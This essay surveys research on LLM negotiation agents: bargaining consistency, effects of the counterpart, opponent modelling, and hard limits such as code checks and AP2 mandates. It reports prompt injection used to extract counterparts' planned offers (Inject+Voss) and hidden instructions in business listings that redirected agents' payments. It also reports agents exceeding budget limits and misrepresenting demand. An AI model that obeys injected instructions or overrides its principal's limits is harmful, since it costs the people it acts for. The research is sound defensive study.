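Stronger models are better at obeying stated limits, but the evidence that they bargain more consistently is mixed.

The supply-chain results offer the best evidence that flagship models behave more consistently. They signed fewer loss-making contracts and divided the surplus more steadily, with a standard deviation in the buyer's share of 0.30, compared with 0.44 for baseline models. Part of the flagship figure comes from differences between the three models' averages. Removing those differences leaves about 0.20 for flagships, 0.27 for mid-range models and 0.44 for baseline models. The comparison is imperfect because these figures still include the effect of different costs of delay, which should change the division, and a few loss-making contracts may have inflated the baseline figure.

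In Yagubyan's results, by contrast, the smaller models scored higher. GPT-4.1-mini entered details more consistently than the larger GPT-4.1 (0.81 against 0.69), and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better than GPT-4o. With only 19 tasks, the margins of error overlap, so the smaller models may not be more consistent, but neither comparison suggests that the larger ones are.

More reasoning does not reliably make an agent's behaviour more repeatable either. When Andric raised a small Gemini model's reasoning effort from minimal to medium in a banking scenario, the number of different sequences in 15 runs rose from two to eight, though none ended in agreement. In the supply-chain game, more reasoning shortened GPT-5.2's negotiations without significantly changing how it divided the surplus.

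Shah and colleagues tested four models, all "mini" or "nano" versions and none a flagship even at the time, so their experiment can't support their broad conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. The supply-chain study tested a wider range, but OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since. Both studies used imaginary money, so neither can show how the same agents would behave with a firm's own prompts, checks and suppliers.

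A principal who changes vendors may also find that strong models differ more from one another than weak ones do. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's share was 38% with GPT-5.2, 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 91% with Qwen3-Max. Among the three baseline models, the buyer's share ranged from 40% to 53%.

Strong models may be harder for a counterpart to read. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a language model classified the agents' messages and private reasoning. On average, it labelled 11.1% of flagship buyers' turns as misrepresenting their level of demand, compared with 4.5% for baseline buyers. A stronger agent could therefore be safer for its principal while giving the other side less reliable information.

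## How a counterpart can change an agent's behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends only partly on its own model and code. Each side's offers and messages become input to the other side's agent, so both agents' policies affect how the negotiation goes. A seller's agent that makes the same offers in every sale may get 70 from one buyer and 92 from another.

### The price depends on the pair

The formula-following buyer again has a limit of 100, an opening offer of 50 and ten rounds to negotiate. It meets three sellers, each with a limit of 60 and an opening price of 110. The steady seller lowers its price by 5 a round. The late seller follows the formula with β = 0.2, so it hardly moves until the end. The matching seller lowers its price by as much as the buyer has just raised its offer. The last row of the table shows a buyer that also matches, raising its offer by as much as the seller has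 just lowered its price.

| Buyer | Steady seller | Late seller | Matching seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | 70 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| β = 1 | 80 | 93.6 | 80 |
| β = 5 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| Matches the seller | 80 | 79.5 | No deal |

Holding out saves the buyer more than 20 against the steady seller, but only 1 against the matching seller, which doesn't move until the buyer does. Against the matching seller, the buyer with β = 5 also closes the deal in round 1 rather than round 10, so it would be the better choice if delay cost more than 1 in total. The matching buyer does reasonably well against the first two sellers but never reaches a deal with the matching seller, because each waits for the other to concede first. Testing it only against the first two sellers would not have revealed this problem.

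Two different policies can also look identical until the counterpart changes. The buyer with β = 1 raises its offer by 5 a round, so the matching seller lowers its price by 5 a round, just as the steady seller does. Both sales have the same offers and the same final price of 80. With the β = 5 buyer, the two sellers' prices differ by 10.

Small differences grow when both agents react to each other. Suppose the buyer returns a share a of the seller's last concession, and the seller returns a share b of the buyer's. If the buyer concedes one extra point, the seller gives b, the buyer then gives ab, and so on. In total, the gap closes by

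(1 + b)/(1 − ab)

Suppose the buyer makes a first concession, and each agent then concedes a fixed share of the other's last concession. If the seller ignores the buyer's concessions, the total conceded by both is just the buyer's first step. If both shares are 0.9, the total approaches 10 times that step. For example, two agents with shares of 0.9 might open at 50 and 110. If the buyer's first step is 7, they agree on about 82 in round 10. If it is 5, they never get closer than 10 apart.

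### The MIT competition

Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues ran the MIT competition that Therapist 2.0 entered. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts, practised on the sale of a lamp, and got feedback from a first round in which their agents bargained over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract, and each agent played both roles against every other agent. The organisers ran all the agents on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, so that differences in results would come mainly from the prompts. Because the model never varied, the competition can't show whether the prompt matters more than the model.

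A language model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (firmness in pursuing the agent's own interests). Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises, though often on slightly worse terms. In the sale of the table, an agent with a prompt rated 50 points warmer earned about $6 less per completed deal, but about $6 more across all negotiations, counting those without a deal as zero.

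Dominance had no consistent effect on whether the two sides reached a deal, and it clearly raised an agent's average earnings only in the sale of the chair. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent instructed to win by ruthless tactics, regardless of fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Its coldness probably hurt its results more than its dominance did, since Therapist 2.0 combined dominance with warmth and did well.

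In every exercise, an agent's earnings rose more with the warmth of its counterpart's prompt than with the warmth of its own. In the table exercise, 50 extra points of warmth were worth about $13.50 to the agent if they were in the counterpart's prompt and $6 if they were in its own.

These averages are of little use for forecasting a single deal. In the two price negotiations, the warmth and dominance of both agents together explained only about 1% of the variation in what an agent earned. An agent's average was easier to forecast, since the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations, but it also depends on who else takes part. Entrants who competed in both rounds tended to make their prompts less warm and more dominant for the second round, so an agent that did well in the first would have met tougher counterparts there.

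Warmth may not help in every market. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. The entrants also chose their own wording, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that helped.

Two of the most successful tactics relied on features of language models. The overall winner, NegoMate, used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Before each negotiation, NegoMate worked through its aims, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. People can prepare this way too, but not for hundreds of negotiations in a row.

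The other tactic was prompt injection, which means putting instructions for a language model into text it will read as part of its task. An agent called Inject+Voss used it to make counterparts reveal the offers they were planning, including their best and final one. When a counterpart then proposed something worse, Inject+Voss pressed for better terms. It was among the best agents at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% on counterparts' ratings of the experience. Agents had no memory of earlier negotiations with the same counterpart, so the competition didn't test whether that ill will would have lost Inject+Voss later deals.

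### When different models meet

*The Automated but Risky Game* varied the model instead of the prompt. It paired nine models as buyers and sellers of real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both sides were given the retail price, but only the seller was given the wholesale cost, and only the buyer was given its budget. Budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

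The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Project Deal found price gaps of similar size for buyers and sellers, so this asymmetry may not hold in other markets.

DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger negotiators, got an average discount of 6.1% from a copy of itself and 17.4% from GPT-3.5. A principal who had tested it only against that copy would have badly underestimated what it could get from a weaker seller. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that weaker sellers lost up to 14% in profit, but the 14% is the fall in the average sale price, so the loss of profit must have been larger.

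The counterpart also affected how often agents broke their own limits. Buyers had instructions to reject any deal above their budget, and sellers any deal below their cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the worst record, with a violation rate of 11.8% as a buyer and 7.9% as a seller. For o4-mini, a stronger model, the rates were 3.0% and 0.3%. But no buyer overspent when its budget was at least the retail price, and o4-mini sold below cost only when the buyer's budget was also below that cost. The equivalent in the running example is a seller with a limit of 60 meeting a buyer who can pay only 48. The right outcome is no deal, but a seller under pressure to reach one may accept a price below its limit. Someone who tested the seller only on buyers who could afford 60 might conclude that it always respects its limit.

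In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900. A price check in the scaffold would have stopped that deal. Some of the recorded violations may be measurement errors, because a language model determined when the two sides had agreed and at what price.

The buyers' prompts told them not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but some buyers with budgets above the retail price revealed them early in the conversation, usually because the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, and the buyer accepted a price above retail. A check on the budget would not have prevented this kind of loss.

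Buyers with large budgets seemed to bargain less hard. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can stay within budget only by getting a discount. Other buyers bargained too hard and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they ran out of rounds. This happened mostly with weaker models on low budgets.

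### Manipulation in a simulated market

In a market, a seller can influence a buyer's agent before they discuss a price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions. They invented awards or satisfied customers, spread fear about competitors, or hid instructions to the customers' agents in the text.

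The effect depended heavily on the customer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although the more forceful hidden instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the business that used them. The two small models also paid more to businesses that made up awards or customers. These models are all about a year old or older, so the results are a better guide to which kinds of weakness to look for than to how common they are now.

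Agents that resisted misleading text could still be influenced in other ways. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest preferences, and in some conditions it never chose a later proposal. The customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equal offers, but a business that knows about this habit can win orders by replying quickly instead of charging less.

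This habit may also help explain why customers often did worse with more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may arrive first. A business can therefore change what an agent buys from others just by being on the list.

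### Responsiveness and manipulability

A negotiator has to respond to its counterpart. If a buyer can get the same good elsewhere for 75, a seller that insists on 85 will lose the sale. Changing an offer becomes a problem when the reason has nothing to do with the deal. Agent C's price, for example, depends on the buyer's greeting.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the agent is responding to information relevant to the deal, such as the other side's alternatives, costs, deadline or ability to deliver. A tester can send a seller's agent several versions of the same message, with the buyer's offer unchanged, and compare the replies. The table shows how three imaginary agents with a limit of 60 might respond.

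| What the buyer adds | Rigid agent asks | Responsive agent asks | Manipulable agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Proof of a rival offer at 75 | 85 | 74 | 80 |
| An unproven claim of such an offer | 85 | 85 | 74 |
| Flattery | 85 | 85 | 72 |

A rigid agent is the easiest to predict and impossible to manipulate, but it loses every buyer who really has a better offer. A manipulable agent makes larger concessions in response to flattery than in response to proof. The tester has to run each version several times. The tester should also record what the agent reveals and when it walks away, because a message can do harm without changing the next price.

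Unproven claims are harder to judge because they might be true. Suppose a buyer tells a selling agent that it has a rival offer. If the agent holds at 85, it gains 25 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. If it lowers its price to 74, it gains 14 either way. Lowering the price is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 44% chance of being true. If a fifth of buyers have a rival offer and always mention it, and half of the rest pretend to have one, only a third of such claims are true and the agent should hold at 85. If only a quarter of the rest pretend, half the claims are true and the agent should lower its price. A fair test must therefore specify how often buyers lie and give the agent some way to know this.

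Opening offers raise a similar problem. If a buyer opens at 20 instead of 50 and then raises its offer by 5 a round, a seller that matches its concessions sells for 65 instead of 80. A low opening might be evidence that the buyer can't pay much. But if buyers open low whatever their limits, the opening isn't evidence of what they can pay, and the seller has lost 15 by responding to it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* suggests that language models have a related weakness. The agents in the study tended to accommodate the latest move rather than trade concessions according to what they had learned about the other side. Making them write out what they would give and what they would ask for in return did not solve the problem.

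Tone can carry information too, so a tester has to separate it from the terms on offer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) allows this because a program decides the counterpart's offers and a separate layer puts them into words without affecting the economic outcome. The MIT competition did not separate the two. Its warm agents may also have made better offers, so we can't tell how much their counterparts were responding to the warmth itself.

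Hidden instructions are a simpler case. A counterpart has no authority over the other side's agent, so instructions hidden in its messages should not change what that agent offers, accepts or reveals. Passing a test for this shows only that the agent resisted the messages in the test, and a counterpart that deals with it every day can try many others.

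## Predicting an unfamiliar agent from its past games

A negotiator that cannot read its counterpart's prompt or code can still infer the counterpart's preferences or policy from its moves, which is called opponent modelling. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) surveyed nearly two decades of such methods in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*. They found that each method is designed to estimate one or more of four things: which offers the counterpart will accept, when its deadline is, how it ranks possible deals, and what it will offer next.

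### Learning from one offer

Suppose a seller faces a buyer who opened at 50 and has ten rounds to negotiate. Based on past sales, the seller believes that 40% of such buyers are "steady" and raise their offer by 5 each round (β = 1), while 60% are "late" and barely raise it until the end (β = 0.2). Offers differ slightly from the formula, so one offer is not enough to tell which type the buyer is.

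In round 1, the formula gives 55 for a steady buyer and 50 for a late one. This buyer offers 53. Say that 12% of steady buyers and 4% of late buyers make that offer in round 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's starting probability by the chance that it would have made the offer, and divides by the total:

P(steady | 53) = (0.4 × 0.12) / (0.4 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 0.048 / 0.072 = 2/3

The odds that the buyer is steady have moved from 3 to 2 against, to 2 to 1 in favour. In round 2, a steady buyer should offer about 60 and a late one about 50, so the average forecast rises from 54 to 56.70. Neither type is likely to offer 56.70, though, so a seller deciding whether to wait should consider both possibilities. If the next offer is 59, the seller can be almost certain that the buyer is steady.

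The seller can then estimate the buyer's limit. If a buyer starts at 50 and adds 5 a round, a deadline of round 10 implies a limit of 100. But if the deadline is really round 12, the limit is 110. Several methods in the survey use this link to estimate the limit and the deadline together, so an error in one carries over to the other.

A forecast of an agent's offers can also predict which offers it will accept. Baarslag and colleagues note that many agents accept any offer at least as good for them as the one they are about to make, as the formula-following buyer does. An agent built on a language model need not follow that rule, so a forecaster has to learn separately what it will accept.

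### What the classical methods assume

The calculation above assumes that the buyer is one of the two types, and Bayes' rule can only shift probability between those types. A buyer that matches the seller's concessions would look just as steady to a seller who lowers the price by 5 each round, but it would stop conceding as soon as the seller did.

A longer list of types reduces this risk but can quickly become unmanageable. If there are five possible ways to score each issue, a six-issue contract has 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations.

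Another approach is to assume a formula and estimate its unknown numbers, such as β and the limit, from the offers so far. This is faster, but it fails if the counterpart uses a different formula. Neural networks can learn patterns without a formula, but they usually need a large database of past negotiations. They can also contain hidden assumptions. One early network that Baarslag and colleagues describe used only the counterpart's last five offers as input, so it could not account for how the counterpart responded to the other side's moves.

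Some agents in research competitions used a much simpler method, counting how often an opponent repeated or changed each request. A buyer that keeps asking for delivery in ten days probably wants that date, while one that keeps changing the date probably cares little about it.

Many of these methods had plenty of offers to work with, because the older agents could exchange thousands in less than a minute. Agents that bargain in prose exchange far fewer. Shapira and colleagues studied games played by student-built agents, in which bargaining over how to split a sum lasted six rounds on average and negotiations over a price lasted 2.6. A forecaster therefore has to rely mostly on earlier games and on what is known about other agents.

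### Ninety-one agents built by students

Shapira and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on more than 60,000 games played by 13 language models from six companies, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, all with identical prompts. The predictor then forecast the decisions of 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. These agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash or the closely related Flash-Lite, so they differed mainly in their scaffolds (prompts, control code and fallback rules) rather than in their models, as the training agents had.

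The predictor treats each decision as a row in a table. Some columns describe the state of the game, such as the round, the current offer and what happened in up to five earlier rounds. Others summarise the latest messages as a few numbers. A third group comes from a small language model, called the Observer, which reads the game and the conversation so far.

To predict whether an agent will accept an offer, the program fills in a table row for that offer and leaves the answer blank. The table also includes up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 models and every decision from up to 16 of the agent's own past games, all with their answers. Another column marks which rows belong to the agent. A model built for tables then estimates the missing answer from the completed rows, without retraining.

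The Observer's prompt leads it to the point where its next word would be "accept" or "reject". The program then copies the numbers that the Observer has computed internally and ignores the word itself. The internal numbers were more useful than the answer. In one comparison, with 16 past games, forecasts of acceptance in bargaining had an AUC of 0.756 when they used only the state of the game. (The AUC is the chance that an accepted offer had a higher forecast than a rejected one.) Adding the Observer's own estimate of the chance of acceptance raised the AUC to 0.767, while adding its internal numbers raised it to 0.793. Adding both did no better than adding the internal numbers alone.

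This is probably because the estimate reduces everything the Observer has computed to one number, which reflects how that small model predicts a negotiator will behave. The internal numbers hold much more information, and the table model can learn from thousands of real decisions which parts of it are associated with acceptance. The experiment does not show what the useful numbers represent.

The table gives the AUC of the full predictor with the best Observer.

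| Past games of the agent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a split | 0.666 | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.793 | 0.831 |
| Negotiating a price | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.852 |

In bargaining, each doubling of the number of past games from two onwards added almost 0.04, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off by 16 games. In price negotiations, past games mattered much less because the forecasts were already good without them. One likely reason is that some of these negotiations allowed only one offer, so an agent had little to consider except whether the price was better than no deal.

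An AUC of 0.83 is good enough to help someone who makes many offers, but not to rely on for any single offer. Suppose the forecasts for accepted and rejected offers follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is set so that 80% of the offers the agent would accept score above it. About 30% of the offers it would reject would also score above the cut-off, compared with 59% at an AUC of 0.67. If the agent would accept half of all offers, about 73% of those above the cut-off would succeed. A seller could use such forecasts to decide which of a hundred buyers to press for a higher price, but someone with one house to sell would still have a more than one-in-four chance of being wrong.

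The Observer also improved forecasts of the agent's next offer in bargaining. With 16 past games, the typical error on a $10,000 split fell from $552 to $473 when the program also used the Observer's internal numbers. For the surplus of 40 in the running example, that is equivalent to a drop from about 2.20 to 1.90. In price negotiations, the earlier offers already gave good forecasts, and the Observer made no clear difference.

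Shapira and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the past games and asked it for forecasts directly, without letting it reason first. With 16 games, it reached an AUC of only about 0.77 in bargaining, even though it is far larger than the Observers. In a small trial with reasoning, some of its scores improved and others got worse. Stronger models are now available, so this comparison does not show that a table will always predict better than a language model.

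The study has other limitations. The 91 agents came from only 34 teams, because Shapira and colleagues counted each team's revised versions separately. Only 72 agents contributed to the acceptance scores in bargaining, and only 39 to those in price negotiations. All 91 used one model family, so the results don't show how well the predictor would work on agents that differ in both model and scaffold, as agents in a real market would. The 13 models the predictor learned from were all released in early 2025 or earlier.

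### What a few test questions can reveal

Someone who can question an agent directly can build a record of its choices without waiting for one to accumulate. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in games of cooperation, competition and coordination. Its method used a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to predict unseen choices, with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70. An R² of 0.51 means that the typical error is about 30% smaller than it would be from always guessing the average. At 0.70, it is about 45% smaller.

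The study also examined why models seem to cooperate more with copies of themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had tested for this effect in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. Za and her co-authors found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to decide as it did. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy.

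One can see the logic in the game where a buyer and a seller each decide whether to bind their agents, to limits of 70 and 90. Each gains 20 if both stay flexible, and nothing if both are bound. A side that expects the other to make the same choice will therefore stay flexible. With the gains used earlier, flexibility is better whenever the chance of a match is above one half. (Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither side's choice causes the other's.)

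An agent's beliefs about a stranger may matter as much as who the stranger is, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that language models tend to judge other models as highly similar to themselves. It also found that models differ drastically in how they respond to evidence of similarity, although some respond consistently across games and prompts.

The same instruction to be "rational" also had opposite effects on different models in Za and colleagues' study, so a counterpart who saw it in an agent's prompt would still need to know which model received it. The models also differed in how readily they forgave a player who had exploited them. The Decoder's *researchers reveal that ai models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that, in another set of repeated games, Google's Gemini cooperated again about 3% of the time after being exploited, compared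 with 16% to 47% for OpenAI's models and about 63% for Anthropic's Claude.

Players in these games choose from a few fixed moves, so the results may not carry over to haggling over a price. A counterpart could guess which model an agent uses and pay to question the same model, but it would not have the agent's prompt or scaffold. Those can matter even when agents run on nearly the same model, as the students' agents did. When Shapira and colleagues removed the column that marked an agent's own past decisions, the AUC in bargaining fell from 0.83 to 0.78.

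### From past games to future ones

In the student experiment, Shapira and colleagues picked an agent's past games at random from all those that one version of it had played. Some of these games may have taken place after the ones they were used to predict, so the experiment did not test whether an agent's past predicts its future. A new version counted as a new agent, so the past games always came from the same version as the games being predicted. A firm that faces the same supplier's agent for a year cannot rely on this, because the agent may change without notice.

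Even a small chance of such a change limits how sure a seller can be from a buyer's record. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the provider has updated the buyer's model since the last recorded deal, and that an updated agent is equally likely to be steady or late. The seller then can't be more than 97.5% sure that the buyer will be steady in the next negotiation, however many steady offers it has on record.

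A forecaster can respond by giving recent games more weight, as one method in the survey does. Another method assumes that the counterpart switches between known strategies and estimates how likely each switch is. But discounting old games leaves less data to learn from. If an update made 12 of 16 past games irrelevant, the AUC in bargaining might fall from 0.83 to about 0.75, the level reached with four games. Testing the new model directly would help show how much had changed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) provides 38 games that researchers can rerun on each new model. Its title suggests that forecasts of cooperation may be the most likely to go out of date.

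The agent may also change its behaviour because it is being watched. Baarslag and colleagues call learning a counterpart's strategy a "moving target" problem, because the counterpart may respond to offers based on the forecast. Shapira and colleagues applied the predictor to records of games that had already taken place, so the students' agents had no reason to mislead it, but an agent that expects its record to be used against it does. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 turns down five deals at 80, giving up a gain of 20 each time, so that sellers will think it never pays more than 70. If the price of its later deals then falls from 80 to 70, the buyer recovers the 100 it gave up after ten of them.

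Acting on a forecast can make it less reliable even if the agent never changes, because the predictor learns only from responses to offers that past counterparts chose to make. A seller who has seen a buyer's agent respond only to prices between 70 and 85 has little evidence of how it would respond to 95. But a seller who thinks the buyer concedes easily may want to try that price.

Unusually large deals raise the same difficulty. If a seller has delivered in all of 50 small sales, the buyer can be 95% confident that the seller's failure rate in such sales is below about 6%. On an order worth 8,000, a 6% risk of non-delivery would still cost the buyer 480 on average. The true risk may be higher, because a dishonest seller gains much more by not delivering a large order, and may have made the small deliveries to win it. Bellot and his co-authors' argument about new situations applies here,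 since the record fits both an honest seller and one waiting for a big enough order.

### When only one side keeps records

A large firm will usually know more about its counterparts' agents than they know about its own. Walmart could collect records of thousands of negotiations in a year, while a supplier might see one or two. If a supplier's agent has never met Walmart's, its forecasts will resemble those in the first column of the table, while Walmart's might resemble those in the last. Shapira and colleagues plan to release their data on the students' agents, which would help small firms learn how agents behave in general but would not give them a record of the particular agent they face.

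Whether records held by only one side hurt the other depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 makes a single offer to each of many sellers, all with a reservation price of 60. Some sellers have a soft agent that accepts 65, and the rest have a firm agent that refuses anything below 80. A buyer without records has to offer everyone the same price. With good records, it can offer 65 to the soft agents and 80 to the firm ones.

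| Soft agents | Buyer's records | Offer | Buyer's average gain | Sellers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 80 to all | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | Complete | 65 or 80 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| 70% | None | 65 to all | 24.5 | 3.5 |
| 70% | Complete | 65 or 80 | 30.5 | 9.5 |

If half the agents are soft, the records only move money from sellers with soft agents to the buyer. If 70% are soft, a buyer without records offers 65 to everyone and loses the deals with firm agents. With records, the buyer makes those deals too, which benefits both the buyer and the sellers with firm agents and leaves no one worse off.

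A forecast based on the agent's records can change what the buyer offers even if it isn't very accurate. An offer of 65 is worth more to the buyer than an offer of 80 if the chance that the agent is soft exceeds 20/35, or about 57%. So a forecast that is wrong four times in ten can still lead the buyer to offer 65, which costs the seller 15 if the agent is soft and loses the sale if it is firm.

Opponent models can also help both sides when a contract has several issues. The buyer in the first section preferred paying 80 for delivery in ten days to paying 70 for delivery in thirty. A seller who has learned this from past deals can offer faster delivery at a higher price, and both may gain. An agent that hides everything about itself to avoid exploitation gives up such deals. Baarslag and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent should also model what its opponent has learned about it, so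 that it can reveal what helps find a better deal and conceal what would only weaken its position.

Shapira and colleagues warn that firms could use predictors like theirs to find and exploit an agent's pattern of concessions without telling the other side. They propose disclosure norms like those that protect consumers. A seller who learned that a buyer was using such a predictor could instruct a soft agent to hold out for 80. But the seller would still know nothing about how the buyer's agent behaves, and the buyer would soon see from its records that the seller's agent had changed.

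## Limiting what an agent can agree to

A forecast based on an agent's record gives only probabilities, and an update to the agent can make the forecast useless. A principal who wants more certainty can narrow the agent's choices instead, which leaves less to forecast. The agent is then less flexible, and someone has to enforce the restriction.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest restriction is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never pay more than 100". This doesn't reduce the agent's flexibility, but it doesn't guarantee compliance either, because only the language model enforces the limit. The model usually stays within it but could still offer 110. In the supply-chain game, the weaker models signed loss-making contracts despite instructions never to accept a loss, and in Project Deal, requests for aggressive bargaining barely affected prices.

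A low failure rate is less reassuring when the seller can keep trying. If each message has a 1% chance of getting the agent to exceed its limit, a seller who sends 50 messages succeeds about 40% of the time.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's standard for purchases by agents (AP2), assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model as a potential attacker. A limit that must hold needs something stronger than a prompt, but prompts still suit things that code cannot easily check, such as politeness or a mild preference for early delivery.

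### A check outside the model

The principal can use ordinary code to block any deal beyond the limit. Suppose the principal is a buyer with a limit of 100, and its agent agrees to pay 120 in ten of 100 purchases. If the principal then adds a check and the agent fails to find a lower price in those ten cases, they end without a deal.

| Price the agent agrees to | Number of purchases | Buyer's gain without the check | Buyer's gain with the check |
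|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 120 | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The check removes every loss and raises the average gain from 14.5 to 16.5. It does not change the other 90 purchases, whose prices still range from 65 to 95, and the principal can predict the next price within that range no better than before.

A limit of 90 would narrow the range, but it would also block the 30 purchases at 95, each of which gained the buyer 5. The limit would be worthwhile only if more than three in eight of the sellers who held out for 95 or 120 accepted 90 instead.

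The principal's certainty depends on what the code checks. A seller might agree to 90 and then add 15 for delivery, so the code should check the total cost. A cap on each purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases. Penalty clauses and automatic renewals are harder to check, because simple code can do so only if the agent has to enter them in fixed fields. A second language model could read the full contract, but a seller who can mislead one model may be able to mislead another.

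The check also has to run before the agent's words take effect. If the agent writes "agreed at 120" and the code blocks only the payment, the seller may already have an enforceable contract.

A careless check can reveal the limit. Suppose the agent's limit is 100, and it haggles over any price up to that but sends a stock refusal to anything higher. A seller who knows only that the limit is between 80 and 120 can ask for 100, then 110, then 105, halving the range each time. About six questions are enough to find the limit to within a point. The developer can prevent this by having the agent refuse in the same way above and below the limit.

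The principal, or the vendor that runs the scaffold, has to enforce this kind of limit. The main drawback is that the agent can no longer make sensible exceptions, such as paying 102 for a good with a much longer warranty. The code could send such cases to the principal, but reviewing them would take up some of the attention that delegation was meant to save.

### Separating the price from the words

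A developer can also make the prices within the limit predictable by setting them outside the language model. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposed this before today's large language models existed. Other researchers had trained neural networks to handle a whole negotiation, which made the networks' strategy hard to control. Training them by trial and error tended to produce degenerate behaviour.

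He He and her co-authors built a system that first chooses a simple move, such as "propose a price of 50". A separate component then puts the move into words, such as a message describing a bike as brand new and offering it for just $50. The developers could set the strategy with hand-written rules or one of two kinds of training, without changing how the system worded its messages. They tested it on an existing bargaining game and on negotiations over real items listed on Craigslist. In human evaluations, it completed the task more often than earlier systems and bargained more like a person.

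Xia and others (2024) applied the same idea to large language models. Their offer generator sets the price, and a language model they call the narrator only writes the message around it.

With this design, the formula-following buyer with β = 1 would offer 75 in round 5 whatever the seller had written. Flattery might make the reply friendlier, but it would not change the offer. Anyone with the formula and its settings could compute every offer in advance, as with the agents of the 1990s. The narrator needs only the current offer. It is not given the buyer's limit of 100, so it cannot reveal that limit to a seller who asks.

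The narrator's wording can still misrepresent the buyer's offer. It might call 75 a final offer when the formula will offer 80 in the next round, or promise to pay in cash. The program also has to translate the seller's messages into inputs for the formula. If the seller writes that they would take 95 for payment within ten days, and the program passes on only the 95, the buyer may accept a condition that the formula didn't include.

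The formula limits flexibility much more than a simple check does. It cannot respond to proof of a rival offer, or trade a higher price for faster delivery, unless its designer provided for it. A compromise is to let the model choose any price within 3 of the formula's. The offer in round 5 would then be between 72 and 78, and the model could make small concessions for good reasons. In either case, the developer enforces the restriction by building it into the agent.

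Later work has weakened the case for using a formula to get good deals, but not the case for using one to make an agent's offers predictable. In the supply-chain game, flagship models signed no loss-making contracts when they bargained with copies of themselves, so they have less need of a formula to do their arithmetic. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) still found language models lacking in strategic depth. It introduced a benchmark of nine settings, including some with deception or a monopoly, and substantially improved the models' bargaining with prompts and further training based on human preferences. Such improvements could make a formula less necessary for getting good deals, but they would not let anyone compute the agent's next offer.

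### Mandates that other firms can check

A check in the buyer's own code protects the buyer only while that code works. A mandate is a recorded statement of what an agent is authorised to agree to, so other firms can apply the limit too.

In September 2025, Google announced AP2, which is built around mandates. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops shared security standards, in April 2026. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop AP2 further.

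Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a pair of shoes while they are away. Under version 0.2 of AP2, this works as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items and merchants. The Payment Mandate limits the payment, for instance with a maximum amount.
2. The user reads and approves both on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls rather than a language model. The software adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check.
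3. The agent finds a merchant and puts together an order, which the merchant signs.
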